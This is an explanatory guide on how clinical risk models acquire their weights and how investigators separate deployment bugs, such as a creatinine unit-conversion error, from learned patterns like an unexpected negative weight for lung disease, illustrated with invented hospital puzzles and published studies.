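# Why a clinical AI system weights its inputs unexpectedly, and how to tell a bug from a learned pattern

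## How a clinical risk model comes by its weights

A clinical risk model is a program that uses a patient's data to estimate the likelihood of an event such as a fall, an infection, a transfer to intensive care or death. Hospitals run these models inside their electronic record systems, and clinicians see the result as a score, a coloured flag or an alert. Some are widely used. Epic, an American vendor of hospital record software, reported in May 2025 that 125 health care organisations were running the first version of its model for sepsis (a life-threatening response to infection) and 78 were running the second, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026).

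Every clinical risk model gives some facts about a patient more weight than others. Occasionally someone notices that a fact moves the score too much, too little or in the wrong direction. For example, one blood test may outweigh all the other inputs, or a serious illness may lower the estimated risk. The cause may be a programming error or an unforeseen pattern in old patient records that the model accurately reproduces. The two can look identical on a clinician's screen, but they need different repairs.

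### From patient records to a running system

In some risk scores, experts choose the weights. For example, experts drew on clinical experience to design the National Early Warning Score 2 (NEWS2), which hospitals across NHS England use to spot deteriorating patients, according to *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration*. When developers train a model instead, they choose what goes into it and the training procedure, and the fitting process sets the weights.

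The ward score eCARTv5 shows how a clinical risk model gets its weights. In *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2025) divided 901,491 admissions to Illinois hospitals into eight-hour blocks. For the start of each block, they assembled 97 inputs, including age, vital signs, laboratory results, nurses' assessments and recent trends. An input (also called a feature or predictor) is a variable the model receives about a patient. They paired the inputs with a label, which is the outcome the model has to predict, as recorded in the training data. Here, the label was whether the patient died on the ward or moved to intensive care in the following eight hours. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit the labels as well as the method allows.

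Developers make choices before training that aren't visible in the finished formula. When a value was missing, the eCARTv5 team carried the last earlier one forward, but they stopped doing this for lactate and blood gas results after 24 hours because staff tend to order those tests only for patients who are already getting worse. Developers also choose the label, which defines the outcome the model is trained to predict. Dutta and colleagues applied three standard definitions of sepsis to the same 198,494 hospital visits and found it in 2.9%, 2.0% or 1.2% of them, depending on the definition. Models trained on different definitions therefore learn to predict somewhat different conditions.

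Training produces a file, and the deployed system is that file together with the code and data feeds that supply its inputs and display its output. For eCARTv5, these included messages in HL7 (a standard format for exchanging data between hospital computers), an engine on cloud servers, and a route for returning each score to the patient's record. At Mass General Brigham, the hospital group that Dutta and colleagues studied, staff also had to find the local equivalent of every input that Epic had specified. A wrong match may not produce an error message, because the model computes a score from whatever number it receives.

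### What a weight is

Logistic regression is the simplest kind of trained model in common use, and an invented example is enough to show how it works. Suppose that two hospitals, A and B, buy the same score for the risk that a ward patient will deteriorate. The hospitals, the score and its numbers are all made up. The formula is:

log-odds = −4.0 + 0.10 × (respiratory rate − 16) + 0.50 × (lactate − 1) + 0.40 × creatinine + 0.03 × (age − 60) − 0.38 × (chronic lung disease)

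Respiratory rate is in breaths per minute. Lactate, in mmol/L, tends to rise when tissues run short of oxygen. Creatinine, in mg/dL, is a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail, and the formula counts any value above 10 as 10. The last input is 1 if the patient has chronic lung disease and 0 if not.

The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Risk models add contributions on the log-odds scale because the total can be any number, whereas a probability has to stay between 0 and 1. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−log-odds)) converts the total back to a probability.

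| Term | This patient | Adds to the log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | −4.0 |
| Respiratory rate | 20 | +0.4 |
| Lactate | 2.0 | +0.5 |
| Creatinine | 1.0 | +0.4 |
| Age | 70 | +0.3 |
| Chronic lung disease | no | 0 |
| Total | | −2.4 |

A log-odds of −2.4 converts to a risk of 8.3%. Commercial products often rescale the risk, so a displayed score of 60 out of 100 doesn't necessarily mean a 60% risk. Dutta and colleagues point this out for Epic's sepsis model.

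A weight is how much, and in which direction, an input moves the model's output. In a logistic regression, the weight is the coefficient, so lactate here has a weight of 0.50 per mmol/L. The effect on the probability depends on where the patient starts. If this patient's lactate rises from 2.0 to 4.0 mmol/L, the log-odds rise by 1.0 and the risk goes from 8.3% to 19.8%. In a patient whose log-odds start at −5.0, the same rise in lactate takes the risk from 0.7% to 1.8%. One also cannot compare inputs by coefficient size alone. Age has a coefficient of only 0.03 per year, but a difference of forty years adds 1.2 to the log-odds, which is more than that rise in lactate adds.

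The coefficients usually come from maximum likelihood, a procedure that searches for the values under which the observed data would have been most probable. It sets all the coefficients together, so the size and sign of each one depend on which other inputs are in the model, as Arnold, Davies and colleagues (2020) explain in *Reflection on modern methods*. If the vendor removed lactate from the ward score and refitted it, the weight on respiratory rate would probably grow, because the two tend to rise together in very sick patients. Many developers also add a penalty that pulls coefficients towards zero, to stop the model from fitting noise. Some penalties set coefficients to exactly zero, as Efthimiou, Seo and colleagues (2024) describe in *Developing clinical prediction models*. An input that every clinician thinks vital can therefore end up with no weight because other inputs already carry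 its information.

Arnold and colleagues conclude that, in general, one should not try to rank inputs by their contribution. That seems too strict for somebody investigating a fault, who has to know which input drove a score. But they are right that a ranking does not show what causes the outcome. Their example is D-dimer, a protein that appears in the blood once clotting has begun. It helps predict a dangerous clot but does not cause one.

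### Models with no single weight per input

The relationship between a measurement and risk is often not a straight line. Very low and very high temperatures are both bad signs, and a single coefficient cannot express that. Ghosh, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Predicting deterioration in general ward using early deterioration indicator*, built a ward score by adding up risks read from a separate curve for each of six inputs. Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, used logistic regression for their model of *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut infection that patients catch in hospital, but divided the values of every numerical measurement into fifths and gave each fifth its own coefficient. In models like these, an input's weight is a curve or a series of steps, so a higher value may raise the risk in one range and lower it in another.

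A boosted-tree model, such as eCARTv5, adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. For example, one invented tree might add 0.3 to the log-odds if the respiratory rate is above 24 and lactate is above 2, and subtract 0.1 otherwise. In that tree, lactate makes no difference for a patient breathing 18 times a minute. In the full model, the effect of lactate depends on the patient's other inputs. A neural network passes its inputs through several layers of weighted sums with a non-linear step between them. Engineers also call the numbers in those layers "weights", but no single one captures the overall effect of lactate or age.

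Anyone who wants one figure per input therefore has to compute a summary, which leaves some information out. Churpek and colleagues measured an input's importance by how much the model's fit improved, on average, when a tree split on it. The highest respiratory rate of the past 24 hours was among the top four inputs, with heart rate, the patient's oxygen supply and lowest systolic blood pressure. This measure has no sign, so it cannot show whether a fast heart rate raises or lowers the score. The team drew separate curves of risk against each input's value to show that.

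The first version of Epic's sepsis model is a regression with fixed coefficients. The second is a set of boosted trees that each customer trains on its own patients, so two hospitals using it can have different weights even when nothing has gone wrong.

### Expectation, trained model and deployed system

When somebody reports an unexpected weight, there may be a mismatch among what the designers expected, what the trained model computes, and what the deployed system does with live data. The expected weight is the sign, rank, size or shape of an input's effect that designers or clinicians wrote down beforehand. If nobody wrote it down, people have to rely on their memory of what they expected, which is likely to change once they have seen the output.

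Even scores that researchers have used for years can contain unexpected weights. One well-known method predicts death in hospital by adding up points for a patient's other illnesses. The points run from −7 to 12, so some diseases lower the predicted risk. *New Morbidity and Comorbidity Scores based on the Structure of the ICD-10* attributes the negative points to the statistical method and cautions that these diseases do not keep patients alive, but this does not explain how any particular negative value arose.

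The difference between a trained model and the deployed system is easier to measure. Ötles and colleagues ran one unchanged model twice on the same 26,864 hospital stays, first with the data that had arrived live and later with data from the hospital's research warehouse, the kind of source they had trained it on. Of the 8,070 inputs, 77% differed between the two at least once, and 20% differed in more than 1% of instances. Overall accuracy barely changed. The chance that the model ranked a patient who became infected above one who did not was 0.767 with live data and 0.783 with warehouse data, a difference that was not statistically significant. But good overall accuracy does not show that a particular patient's score is right. In 46 stays the two scores differed by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and in 41 of those the live feed had failed on many days.

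Churpek and colleagues found a similar drift in 162,335 admissions, where eCARTv5 scores averaged 53 when computed live and 49 when recomputed afterwards. They suspect that staff had corrected some values in the meantime and backdated some vital signs. The live system also produced about 12% more scores, so the two averages do not cover exactly the same moments. Inputs can also be missing when a model runs live. In *Development of a machine learning model to predict intensive care unit bed demand*, information from preassessment and booking forms was 85–95% complete in the historical data but only 45–55% complete in live use.

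A risk score can give unexpected results even if it was never trained. The Pulmonary Embolism Severity Index, a score for patients with a clot in the lung, uses fixed, published points. *Performance of an Electronic Health Record–Based Automated Pulmonary Embolism Severity Index Score Calculator* reports that a calculator built into the hospital record put 23 of 500 patients in a different risk class from the one physicians reached on review. Training cannot have caused those differences, so they must have come from the inputs or the code.

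### Five explanations

A bug is an error in code, configuration or data handling that makes the system compute something other than what its makers specified. A learned pattern is a relationship that the model picked up from the data when training worked as designed, whether or not that relationship is true, useful or safe. Either can be harmless or dangerous, so identifying which one caused a behaviour is not enough to decide whether the behaviour is acceptable. A behaviour is a defect if it fails a requirement, whatever its cause, though the law has its own definitions of "defect".

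An investigator faced with an odd weight has five explanations to sort among.

1. The measurement of the weight is misleading. The score may be fine while the chart or list of reasons beside it gives a false picture. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* includes a frank admission of this sort: owing to the developers' own mistake, one input had the same value for every possible patient, so any attribution to it (a number crediting it with part of a prediction) was meaningless. The predictions were unaffected, since a constant cannot tell patients apart.

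2. There is a bug in deployment. The trained model is as its makers intended, but the live system feeds it a stale value or the wrong field, runs an old copy of the file, or garbles the output on its way to the screen.

3. There is a bug in how the developers built the training data. Perhaps their code attached test results to the wrong patients, or recorded missing values as zero. Training then fitted the corrupted table correctly. This one is awkward to find, because the live system may be passing on perfectly good data and running the model file exactly as delivered.

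4. The model has a learned pattern that is unfit for the intended use, meaning the patients, the moment and the decision for which the maker says the system is meant. The records are accurate and the regularity in them is real, yet acting on it could hurt people, as with a pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as lower-risk.

5. The learned pattern is sound and the expectation was mistaken. *Development and Internal Validation of a Risk Prediction Model for Falls* describes a model for older people in which a common type of stomach-acid medicine helps to predict falls. There is no evidence that these drugs cause falls; they may simply mark out people who are frail or have several illnesses. For deciding whom to examine, that is useful.

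Which of the last two explanations applies depends on the model's intended use, not on the model itself. If a clinic used the falls model to decide whose tablets to stop, the weight on the stomach medicine would be unchanged but unfit for that purpose. More than one explanation can also apply at once. The constant input was a bug in how the developers had built their data, and it was also a misleading measurement for anyone reading the attributions.

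### Two puzzles on the invented wards

Hospitals A and B run the same formula, and each has a panel beside the score that lists the inputs contributing most to it.

Puzzle A occurs only at hospital B. Nearly every patient there scores high, including those the nurses expect to send home the next day, and the panel lists creatinine as the top reason for almost all of them. At hospital A, the scores are spread out and creatinine is rarely the top reason.

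In Puzzle B, which appears at both hospitals, chronic lung disease lowers the score. The clinicians who advised the vendor had expected it to raise the score. If the patient in the table had the disease, the log-odds would fall from −2.4 to −2.78 and the risk from 8.3% to 5.8%. Of two patients who match on the other four inputs, the one with lung disease gets the lower score. Patients with lung disease do not necessarily score lower as a group, though, because their other inputs may differ, and a respiratory rate four breaths a minute faster is enough to cancel the effect.

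## Recording the anomaly and writing down what was expected

An investigation often starts with a remark on the ward, such as "everybody is coming up red today". To turn the remark into evidence, the investigator writes down who noticed the problem, which patients it affected, when each score appeared, what the screen showed and what the observer had expected to see. The record should also include patients whose scores looked right. In Puzzle A, the most telling fact is that hospital A runs the same formula without trouble, which a list of hospital B's strangest cases would not show. Searching for earlier complaints is also worthwhile. RadarFirst, a vendor with an interest in the subject, points out that warning signs can be scattered across support tickets, clinical reports and correspondence with suppliers.

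### Preserving the evidence

Nobody should try a fix before copying everything that produced the scores. The copies should include:

- the model file, with its version number and a checksum (a short code computed from a file's contents, which changes if the contents do);
- the configuration, such as unit conversions, alert thresholds and the rules for filling in missing values;
- the inputs, both as they arrived from the hospital's other systems and as the model received them;
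- the outputs, both the raw probability and the score on the screen.

An investigator with two copies of the inputs can see whether a value was wrong on arrival or went wrong afterwards. If the system deletes its logs on a schedule, somebody has to suspend the deletion.

Looking the values up later in the patient's record is a poor substitute for saving them at the time, because staff correct and backdate entries. Research databases change as well. *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning* (Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues, 2019) used a database of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. When its maintainers rebuilt the database from the raw data, some inputs, including heart rate, had different values for the same patients.

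### Whether to keep using the score

Meanwhile, the tool is still scoring patients, and somebody has to decide whether it should. The IAPP, a professional association for people who work on privacy, lists who may pause or stop a system among the questions an AI incident plan has to answer. If a hospital hasn't decided this in advance, it will have to do so during the incident.

Leaving the score alone makes sense if the odd weight changes few decisions, or if staff would do worse without the score. The risks are that more patients are harmed each day, and that nurses who learn to ignore a faulty score keep ignoring it after the repair.

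A warning is appropriate when staff can recognise the fault at the bedside and allow for it. A nurse can act on "Do not take a low score as reassurance in a patient with chronic lung disease", but not on "scores may be inaccurate".

The case for switching off a score is strongest when it no longer separates sick patients from well ones and staff have something else to use. This happened with QRISK2, a British calculator of heart disease risk. The fair comparison is between the faulty score and whatever staff would use instead, since a hospital that withdraws a mediocre score without replacing it may miss more patients than before. The hospital can also hide the score from staff but keep the tool running, so that every new patient adds to the evidence.

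On the invented wards, hospital B should hide the score and return to a simple chart such as NEWS2, because nearly everyone there has a high score, so it tells staff almost nothing. For Puzzle B, a warning is probably enough at first, but that depends on the alert threshold. Lung disease lowers the log-odds by 0.38, so the hospital should count the patients with lung disease whose log-odds are less than 0.38 below the threshold. Each of them would have set off an alert without the lung disease term. If there are many, the hospital could lower the threshold for patients with lung disease until it understands the cause.

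### Stating an expectation that could turn out wrong

"Lactate matters a lot" is no use as an expectation, because almost any model would satisfy it. An investigator needs statements that the model could contradict, and there are four kinds:

- Sign: a faster respiratory rate raises the score.
- Rank: lactate moves the score more than creatinine does.
- Size: a rise of 2 mmol/L in lactate multiplies the odds by something between 2 and 4.
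- Shape: risk rises at both very low and very high temperatures.

The ward score passes the size test, because a 2 mmol/L rise in lactate adds 1.0 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by 2.7. For a boosted-tree model, the statement also has to specify which patients it covers, because an input's effect there depends on the other inputs. Each expectation needs a date, a source and a note of how sure its author was. It should come from someone who has not yet seen the coefficients or the list of reasons beside the score. People who have seen them can still help in other ways.

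A weight's rank and size are meaningful only on a stated scale, because a coefficient gives the effect per unit and the unit is arbitrary. If the vendor had recorded age in decades instead of years, the weight of age in the ward score would be 0.30 instead of 0.03, but no patient's score would change.

The usual remedy is to multiply each coefficient by the input's standard deviation, a measure of how much its values vary among patients. This makes the inputs comparable, but it can understate the effect of a rare condition on a patient who has it. For a yes-or-no input present in a proportion p of patients, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which is small when the condition is rare. A standard deviation of 0.36 for chronic lung disease means that about 15% of patients have it. The effect per standard deviation is then −0.14, but the full effect for each patient with the disease is −0.38.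 The effect per standard deviation is therefore suitable for ranking inputs across a ward, and the effect per unit for judging what happens to one person. The standard deviations should come from the training data or from a site without the problem, because a fault in hospital B's data feed would also affect any standard deviations calculated from it.

### Where expectations come from

Design documents record what the makers specified, so they are the best source for deciding whether something is a bug. But they may list the inputs without giving the intended weight of each.

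If the hospital is supposed to be running a published formula, its coefficients should match the published ones, and any difference needs explaining. Coefficients from a similar published model are only a rough guide, because they depend on which other inputs are included, how the inputs are coded and which patients were studied. *A conceptual framework for prognostic research* notes that a factor with no significant association on its own may show one when other variables are added to the model.

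Clinical guidelines are a good source for whether a finding raises or lowers risk and at what level it becomes dangerous. But they are written to guide care, and they rarely cover how much a finding adds to the patient's other results.

Clinicians can answer questions about the exact inputs and the local wards when the answers may not be in any document. It is best to ask several clinicians separately, because in a meeting the first confident opinion tends to influence the others, and the group's answer doesn't show how much they disagreed.

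### Why a correct model can contradict a sensible clinician

Clinicians usually expect an input's effect on the score to match its direct causal effect. For example, lung disease makes people more fragile, so they expect it to raise the score. A prediction model instead captures the input's association with the label, given all the other inputs. That association can differ from the causal effect in size and even in sign when nobody has made a mistake.

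Linear regression with two inputs shows how. Rescale both inputs and the outcome to a standard deviation of 1. Let r₁ and r₂ be the correlations of the two inputs with the outcome, and r₁₂ their correlation with each other. The weight on the first input is then

(r₁ − r₁₂ × r₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

In an invented example, white cell count has a correlation of 0.3 with severity of illness, C-reactive protein (another blood marker of inflammation) has a correlation of 0.6, and the two markers have a correlation of 0.7 with each other. On its own, white cell count gets a weight of +0.30. With C-reactive protein in the model, its weight becomes (0.3 − 0.42)/(1 − 0.49), or −0.24. Patients with high white cell counts are still sicker on average, but the new weight compares patients with the same C-reactive protein, and among them, those with higher white cell counts are less ill. The sign flips whenever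 white cell count's correlation with illness is smaller than the product of the other two correlations. The same flip happens in logistic regression, though the formula there is not this simple.

In *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025) built a simulation in which they knew every true cause. They generated 20,000 hospital patients, trained a boosted-tree model to diagnose kidney disease from smoking, high blood pressure, age and insulin prescriptions, and tested it on 100,000 more. The model had an 80% chance of ranking a patient with the disease as higher risk than one without it, and its predicted risks matched the observed rates. They then used SHAP values, which attribute part of a prediction to each input, to see what the model had learned.

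The model's use of three of its four inputs would have alarmed a clinician. Smoking counted least, although it was a cause of kidney disease in the simulation, because it acted through blood pressure, which the model already had. Insulin counted most, although it had no causal effect, because it was a proxy for diabetes, which the model did not receive. Greater age lowered the predicted risk, although age was also a cause of the disease, because the data covered only people in hospital. Carriero and colleagues conclude that model explanations can be a poor basis for judging whether a model is believable.

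Researchers make the same mistake with their own models. *Prediction or causality?*, a review of observational studies, found that 14 of 47 prediction studies (30%) interpreted their predictors causally. Many of those studies also suggested changing the predictors to improve patients' outcomes.

Better wording removes some of the trouble. Clinicians may read "Does lung disease make deterioration more likely?" as a causal question. This version matches the coefficient more closely: "Two patients on this ward have the same age, respiratory rate, lactate and creatinine, and both receive the usual care. One has chronic lung disease. Which is more likely to deteriorate?" It is harder to answer, and some clinicians will say they don't know. That answer is worth recording, because a weak expectation should not count for much against the model.

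### Using disagreement to find faults in the data

The best argument for collecting clinicians' expectations, despite their unreliability, comes from Gennatas and colleagues, who asked clinicians about groups of patients instead of coefficients. They used RuleFit to predict death in hospital from 17 inputs in 24,508 intensive-care cases. RuleFit trains a boosted-tree model, turns each path through its trees into an if-then rule, and fits a penalised regression that keeps only the useful rules. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) gives an example of such a rule for heart disease, which adds 1.2 to the risk if a patient is over 60 and has a certain type of chest pain and a certain pattern on the heart tracing.

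The intensive-care data yielded 126 rules. Fifteen clinicians in San Francisco saw a description of the patients each rule covered, alongside the whole population, and rated the group's risk of death on a five-point scale from "highly decrease" to "highly increase" without seeing the actual death rates. This took them 41 minutes on average. The team ranked the rules once by the clinicians' average rating and once by the death rate in the data, then investigated the rules with the largest gaps between the two ranks. This design avoids much of the causal confusion because both rankings concern how often patients in a group die.

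On the whole, the clinicians agreed with the data. The exceptions exposed two faults.

One discrepancy concerned the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures how responsive a patient is. Clinicians rated a group of patients with very low scores as being at far higher risk than the data showed. The database had recorded the lowest possible score for patients with a breathing tube, whose responsiveness staff could not assess. The team checked this in the rebuilt database and found that 28% of patients with a score below 8 and no tube died, compared with 19% of patients with a tube.

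The other fault involved the ratio of oxygen in a patient's blood to oxygen in the air they breathe, where a high value is a good sign. Clinicians thought that groups with a high ratio were safer than the data showed. The value was missing for 54% of patients, and the developers had filled the gaps with the average, 332.6. Only 6% of patients with a missing value had a breathing tube, compared with 60% of those with a measured value. Patients with a ratio above about 337 therefore had real measurements, and many were on a ventilator. Within that range, 13% of patients with a tube died, compared with 4.6% of those without. The model was using the ratio largely as a proxy for having a tube, which was not among its inputs.

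Comparing only the top ranks would have missed this, because an input can have the expected rank for the wrong reason. The oxygen ratio was the most important input both in a model of the deaths and in a model of the clinicians' answers, so the comparison would have shown perfect agreement.

The clinicians also overestimated the risk of being over 80 for patients whose other measurements were good, and underestimated the risk of high urea and bilirubin, two waste products in the blood. When the team removed the rules with the most disagreement, accuracy fell on patients from the original data but improved on the rebuilt database and on patients from later years. When they kept only the 53 rules with the closest agreement, accuracy fell on the rebuilt database and the later patients too. Disagreement was therefore a good reason to check a rule, but not enough reason to reject it.

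Two later studies adapted the method. Digitale, Franzon and colleagues (2025), in *Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness*, asked 25 doctors, nurses and respiratory therapists about 46 rules for predicting when a child in intensive care could come off a ventilator. They divided each gap in rank by the standard deviation of the experts' answers, so that a gap counted for more when the experts agreed among themselves. A rule 15 places apart thus came out as more suspicious than another 19 places apart. (If every expert gives the same answer, the standard deviation is zero and the division fails, so a small panel needs a constant added to it.)

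An expert's stated expectation can be wrong because the expert misread the question, as may have happened in Digitale and colleagues' most extreme case. The experts ranked one group of children, who had been on the ventilator for 12 hours, 43rd out of 46, where 1st meant the lowest chance of success. In the training data the group ranked 1st, with no successes. Its success rates in the two test sets were 20% and 40%, so the training data may have been unusual. Digitale and colleagues also suspect that the experts took "12 hours" to mean that the child was ready to come off the ventilator, when it meant only that the child was on it at that point. They found no major fault in their data. Removing the three most disputed rules raised accuracy at a second hospital from 0.791 to 0.799 (on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), which they consider unlikely to matter clinically. They also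 warn that experts who share a bias will agree with one another and still be wrong.

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Augmented Prediction of Circulatory and Respiratory Instability*, were more cautious about overruling the data. Three experts independently scored 389 rules for plausibility from 1 to 3, and a rule failed only if it had the lowest plausibility score and was among the least accurate third. A panel of 15 then looked at the patients who had triggered the surviving rules and revised those rules by majority vote. This is a reasonable way to improve a model, but when the aim is to find a fault, experts should rate the rules independently and blind before they see any cases, because seeing the cases can easily lead them to persuade themselves that a pattern is real.

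### The ward score, expected against observed

Suppose the investigator separately asks five clinicians about the invented ward score. None of them has seen its coefficients. They all expect every input to raise the score. They rank lactate and respiratory rate in the top two places, age and creatinine in the next two, and lung disease last.

| Input | Coefficient | Standard deviation | Effect per standard deviation | Expected | Result |
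|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate | +0.50 per mmol/L | 1.5 | +0.75 | Raises; 1st or 2nd | Agrees |
| Respiratory rate | +0.10 per breath/min | 5 | +0.50 | Raises; 1st or 2nd | Agrees |
| Age | +0.03 per year | 15 | +0.45 | Raises; 3rd or 4th | Agrees |
| Creatinine | +0.40 per mg/dL | 0.9 | +0.36 | Raises; 3rd or 4th | Agrees |
| Chronic lung disease | −0.38 if present | 0.36 | −0.14 | Raises; 5th | Rank agrees, sign does not |

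Creatinine ranks second by coefficient alone, which would have made it look suspicious, but it ranks fourth per standard deviation, where the clinicians expected it. Hospital A also uses the same coefficient without trouble, so Puzzle A must arise outside the coefficients. The panel of reasons cannot be the whole explanation, because the scores themselves are too high. Hospital B's patients might really have worse kidneys, as they would if it ran a large dialysis unit, but this is less likely because the nurses expect to send many of them home the next day. The problem is more likely to be in the creatinine values that reach the formula or the code that handles them.

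In Puzzle B, the unexpected sign is in the model file itself, so neither hospital's data feed can have caused it. It came from training. Either the vendor's training table recorded lung disease wrongly, or patients with lung disease in those records really did deteriorate less often than others with the same age, respiratory rate, lactate and creatinine.

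## Checking the software and the data feed

It makes sense to check the software first, and sometimes that check ends the investigation. An analyst with a spreadsheet can recompute a few dozen scores in days, while finding out why training produced a particular coefficient can take much longer and may require data that only the vendor has. The check also makes later attributions more reliable, because an attribution describes the numbers that reached the model. If those numbers are wrong, the attribution will mislead even though its chart looks normal.

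Software faults are common in hospitals. Miliard's *Clinical decision support malfunctions are widespread and persistent, AMIA says* reports a poll of chief medical information officers, who oversee hospitals' clinical software. Of those who answered, 93% had experienced at least one malfunction in a tool that advises clinicians, and two-thirds had malfunctions every year. At one Boston hospital, an alert about thyroid tests for patients on the heart drug amiodarone stopped working because another system had changed its internal identifier for the drug. That alert was a simple rule, but trained models depend on the same kinds of data feed.

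### The replay test

A replay test recomputes a logged prediction from the source data by an independent route and compares the results.

The analyst first picks some scores that people complained about, some that looked right and some at random. If a fault affects a fraction f of scores, the chance that n random cases all miss it is (1 − f)ⁿ. Sixty random cases therefore give about a 95% chance of catching a fault that affects one score in twenty. In the study of gut infections by Ötles and colleagues, the live and recomputed scores differed widely in only 0.17% of hospital stays. An analyst would need about 1,750 random stays for the same chance of including one of these, which would require automating the comparison.

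Next, the analyst rebuilds each input from the source record, such as the laboratory's own system, as it stood at the moment of scoring. A blood test has at least two timestamps, one for when a nurse took the sample and one for when the result reached the record. Only the second shows whether the live system could have used the result. The analyst should work from the vendor's specification instead of the live system's code. If the rebuild uses the live system's conversion table, it will repeat any mistake in the table, and comparing the two sets of inputs won't reveal it.

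A spreadsheet is enough to calculate the invented ward score independently. A boosted-tree model is too large to compute by hand, so the analyst loads a copy of the model file into a separate program, ideally the one the developers used for training.

It is better to compare the inputs before the scores, because a score can hide errors in its inputs. The example patient on the invented wards has a lactate of 2.0 and a creatinine of 1.0. If the data feed swapped the two, the log-odds would be −2.5 instead of −2.4, and the risk would be 7.6% instead of 8.3%. A reviewer might overlook such a small difference in the scores but would easily see the swap in the inputs.

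After comparing the inputs, the analyst runs the independent calculation twice, first with the inputs that the live system logged and then with the rebuilt inputs. The first result should match the logged score to several decimal places, because both come from the same arithmetic on the same numbers. If it doesn't, something is wrong in the scoring, such as an old copy of the model or a mistake in converting the result for display. If the first result matches and the second does not, the problem is in the inputs.

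When several inputs differ, the analyst can correct them one at a time to see which difference matters. Ötles and colleagues did this with whole groups of inputs, using data from the first half of their study. With live data, their model had a 0.769 chance of ranking an infected patient above an uninfected one. When they replaced the medication history with the version from the research warehouse, this rose to 0.787, the largest gain from any group. The two histories differed because the warehouse ran days behind, and the live system filled the gap from newer tables. Replacing the vital signs lowered the figure slightly, to 0.766, so a difference between two sources does not always mean that the live one is worse.

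Some mismatches between the live system and the warehouse are bugs that programmers can fix. The hospital's record system sent the same location information to both, but they converted it into codes differently. Other mismatches occur because data arrive late or change. The flag that marks a laboratory result as abnormal sometimes arrived up to a day after the result, so the live system couldn't use it until then. The start and end dates of medications also changed as doctors revised their plans. The team therefore relied less on unstable inputs. For example, they replaced medication orders, which doctors often cancel, with records of the doses patients received.

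### What each mismatch points to

The pattern of differences across patients often reveals the cause.

| What the comparison shows | Likely cause | How to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| One measurement is wrong by the same factor in every patient | Units | Compare the factor with the known conversion |
| A diagnosis is in the record but not in the input, for some patients only | Code mapping | Group the patients by the exact code in their records |
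| Many unrelated patients have exactly the same value, and the source is blank | Default for missing values | Count how often each value occurs |
| Two inputs contain each other's values | Column order | Swap them back and recompute |
| The input matches an earlier result instead of the latest one | Stale value | Compare the time of each result with the time of the score |
| Events are early or late by a whole number of hours | Time zone | Check scores around midnight and clock changes |
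| All the inputs match but the scores do not | Wrong model version | Compare checksums, then recompute with the older file |

Code mapping converts one system's codes into another's, or into the yes-or-no inputs that a model expects. It often depends on a long list compiled by hand. Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, collected nine cases in which alerts went wrong because of how the software handled the route by which a patient takes a drug. A common cause was a list that included routes by which the drug does not reach the whole body, so an alert meant for tablets might also appear for eye drops. Some of the faults produced false alerts, and others suppressed alerts that should have appeared.

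Defaults for missing values are harder to judge, because a model needs some value and the developers may have chosen the default deliberately. In the pneumonia data behind the odd asthma result, for instance, missing values were coded as normal. The analyst should check whether the live system uses the same default as the training data. In the ward score, a missing lactate entered as 1 adds nothing to the log-odds, but one entered as 0 subtracts 0.5. If the developers trained with one default and the hospital uses the other, every patient without a lactate test gets the wrong score.

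Some time zone errors appear only for part of the year. Suppose a British hospital stores times in Greenwich Mean Time and the scoring software reads them as local time. The times will be right all winter but an hour out once the clocks change at the end of March, so a replay that uses only January's patients will miss the error.

### Puzzle A: creatinine in the wrong units

At hospital B, where nearly everyone has a high score, the analyst replays 60 cases. Age, respiratory rate, lactate and lung disease all match the source records, but creatinine is wrong in every case. For a patient identical to the example patient, the rebuilt creatinine value is 1.0, but the live system received 88.4. The live values for the other patients are also 88.4 times too high, apart from rounding.

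That number is the conversion factor between two units for creatinine, since 1 milligram per decilitre equals 88.4 micromoles per litre. The formula takes creatinine in milligrams per decilitre, but hospital B's laboratory reports it in micromoles per litre, and nobody built the conversion. Hospital A's laboratory reports it in milligrams per decilitre, so the formula works there.

The formula caps creatinine at 10, so the creatinine term becomes 0.40 × 10 = 4.0 instead of 0.4. The log-odds rise from −2.4 to +1.2, and the patient's risk goes from 8.3% to 77%. The analyst's spreadsheet also gives 77% with the logged inputs, so the scoring code is working correctly. With the rebuilt inputs, it gives 8.3%, so the fault is a bug in deployment and the model itself is unchanged.

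Almost everyone's creatinine is above 10 micromoles per litre, so nearly every patient reaches the limit. A 30-year-old who breathes 16 times a minute and has a lactate of 1.0 and a creatinine of 0.8 mg/dL should have a risk of 1.0%, but hospital B's screen shows 29%.

The limit also made the bug harder to recognise. Without it, the creatinine term for the example patient would have been 35.4, and almost every patient would have had a risk of 100%, which somebody would probably have reported on the first day. The vendor may have added the limit to reduce the effect of a mistyped result, but here it turned impossible values into believable ones. A check that rejected impossible values and withheld the score would have been safer.

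A test that checked only how the score ranks patients could have missed the problem. Since nearly everybody gets the same 4.0 for creatinine, the other inputs still put patients in a sensible order. But the score no longer distinguishes healthy kidneys from failing ones. A patient with a creatinine of 8 mg/dL should get 3.2 for it and the example patient should get 0.4, but both get 4.0.

Starting with attributions would have caused confusion. The panel beside the score correctly listed creatinine as the largest contribution, because it added 4.0 to the total. But an attribution that compared each patient with hospital B's average patient would have shown no contribution from creatinine, because nearly everyone had the same value. A reader could have wrongly concluded from the first method that the model relied heavily on kidney function, or from the second that it ignored kidney function.

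### Test patients, other sites and earlier dates

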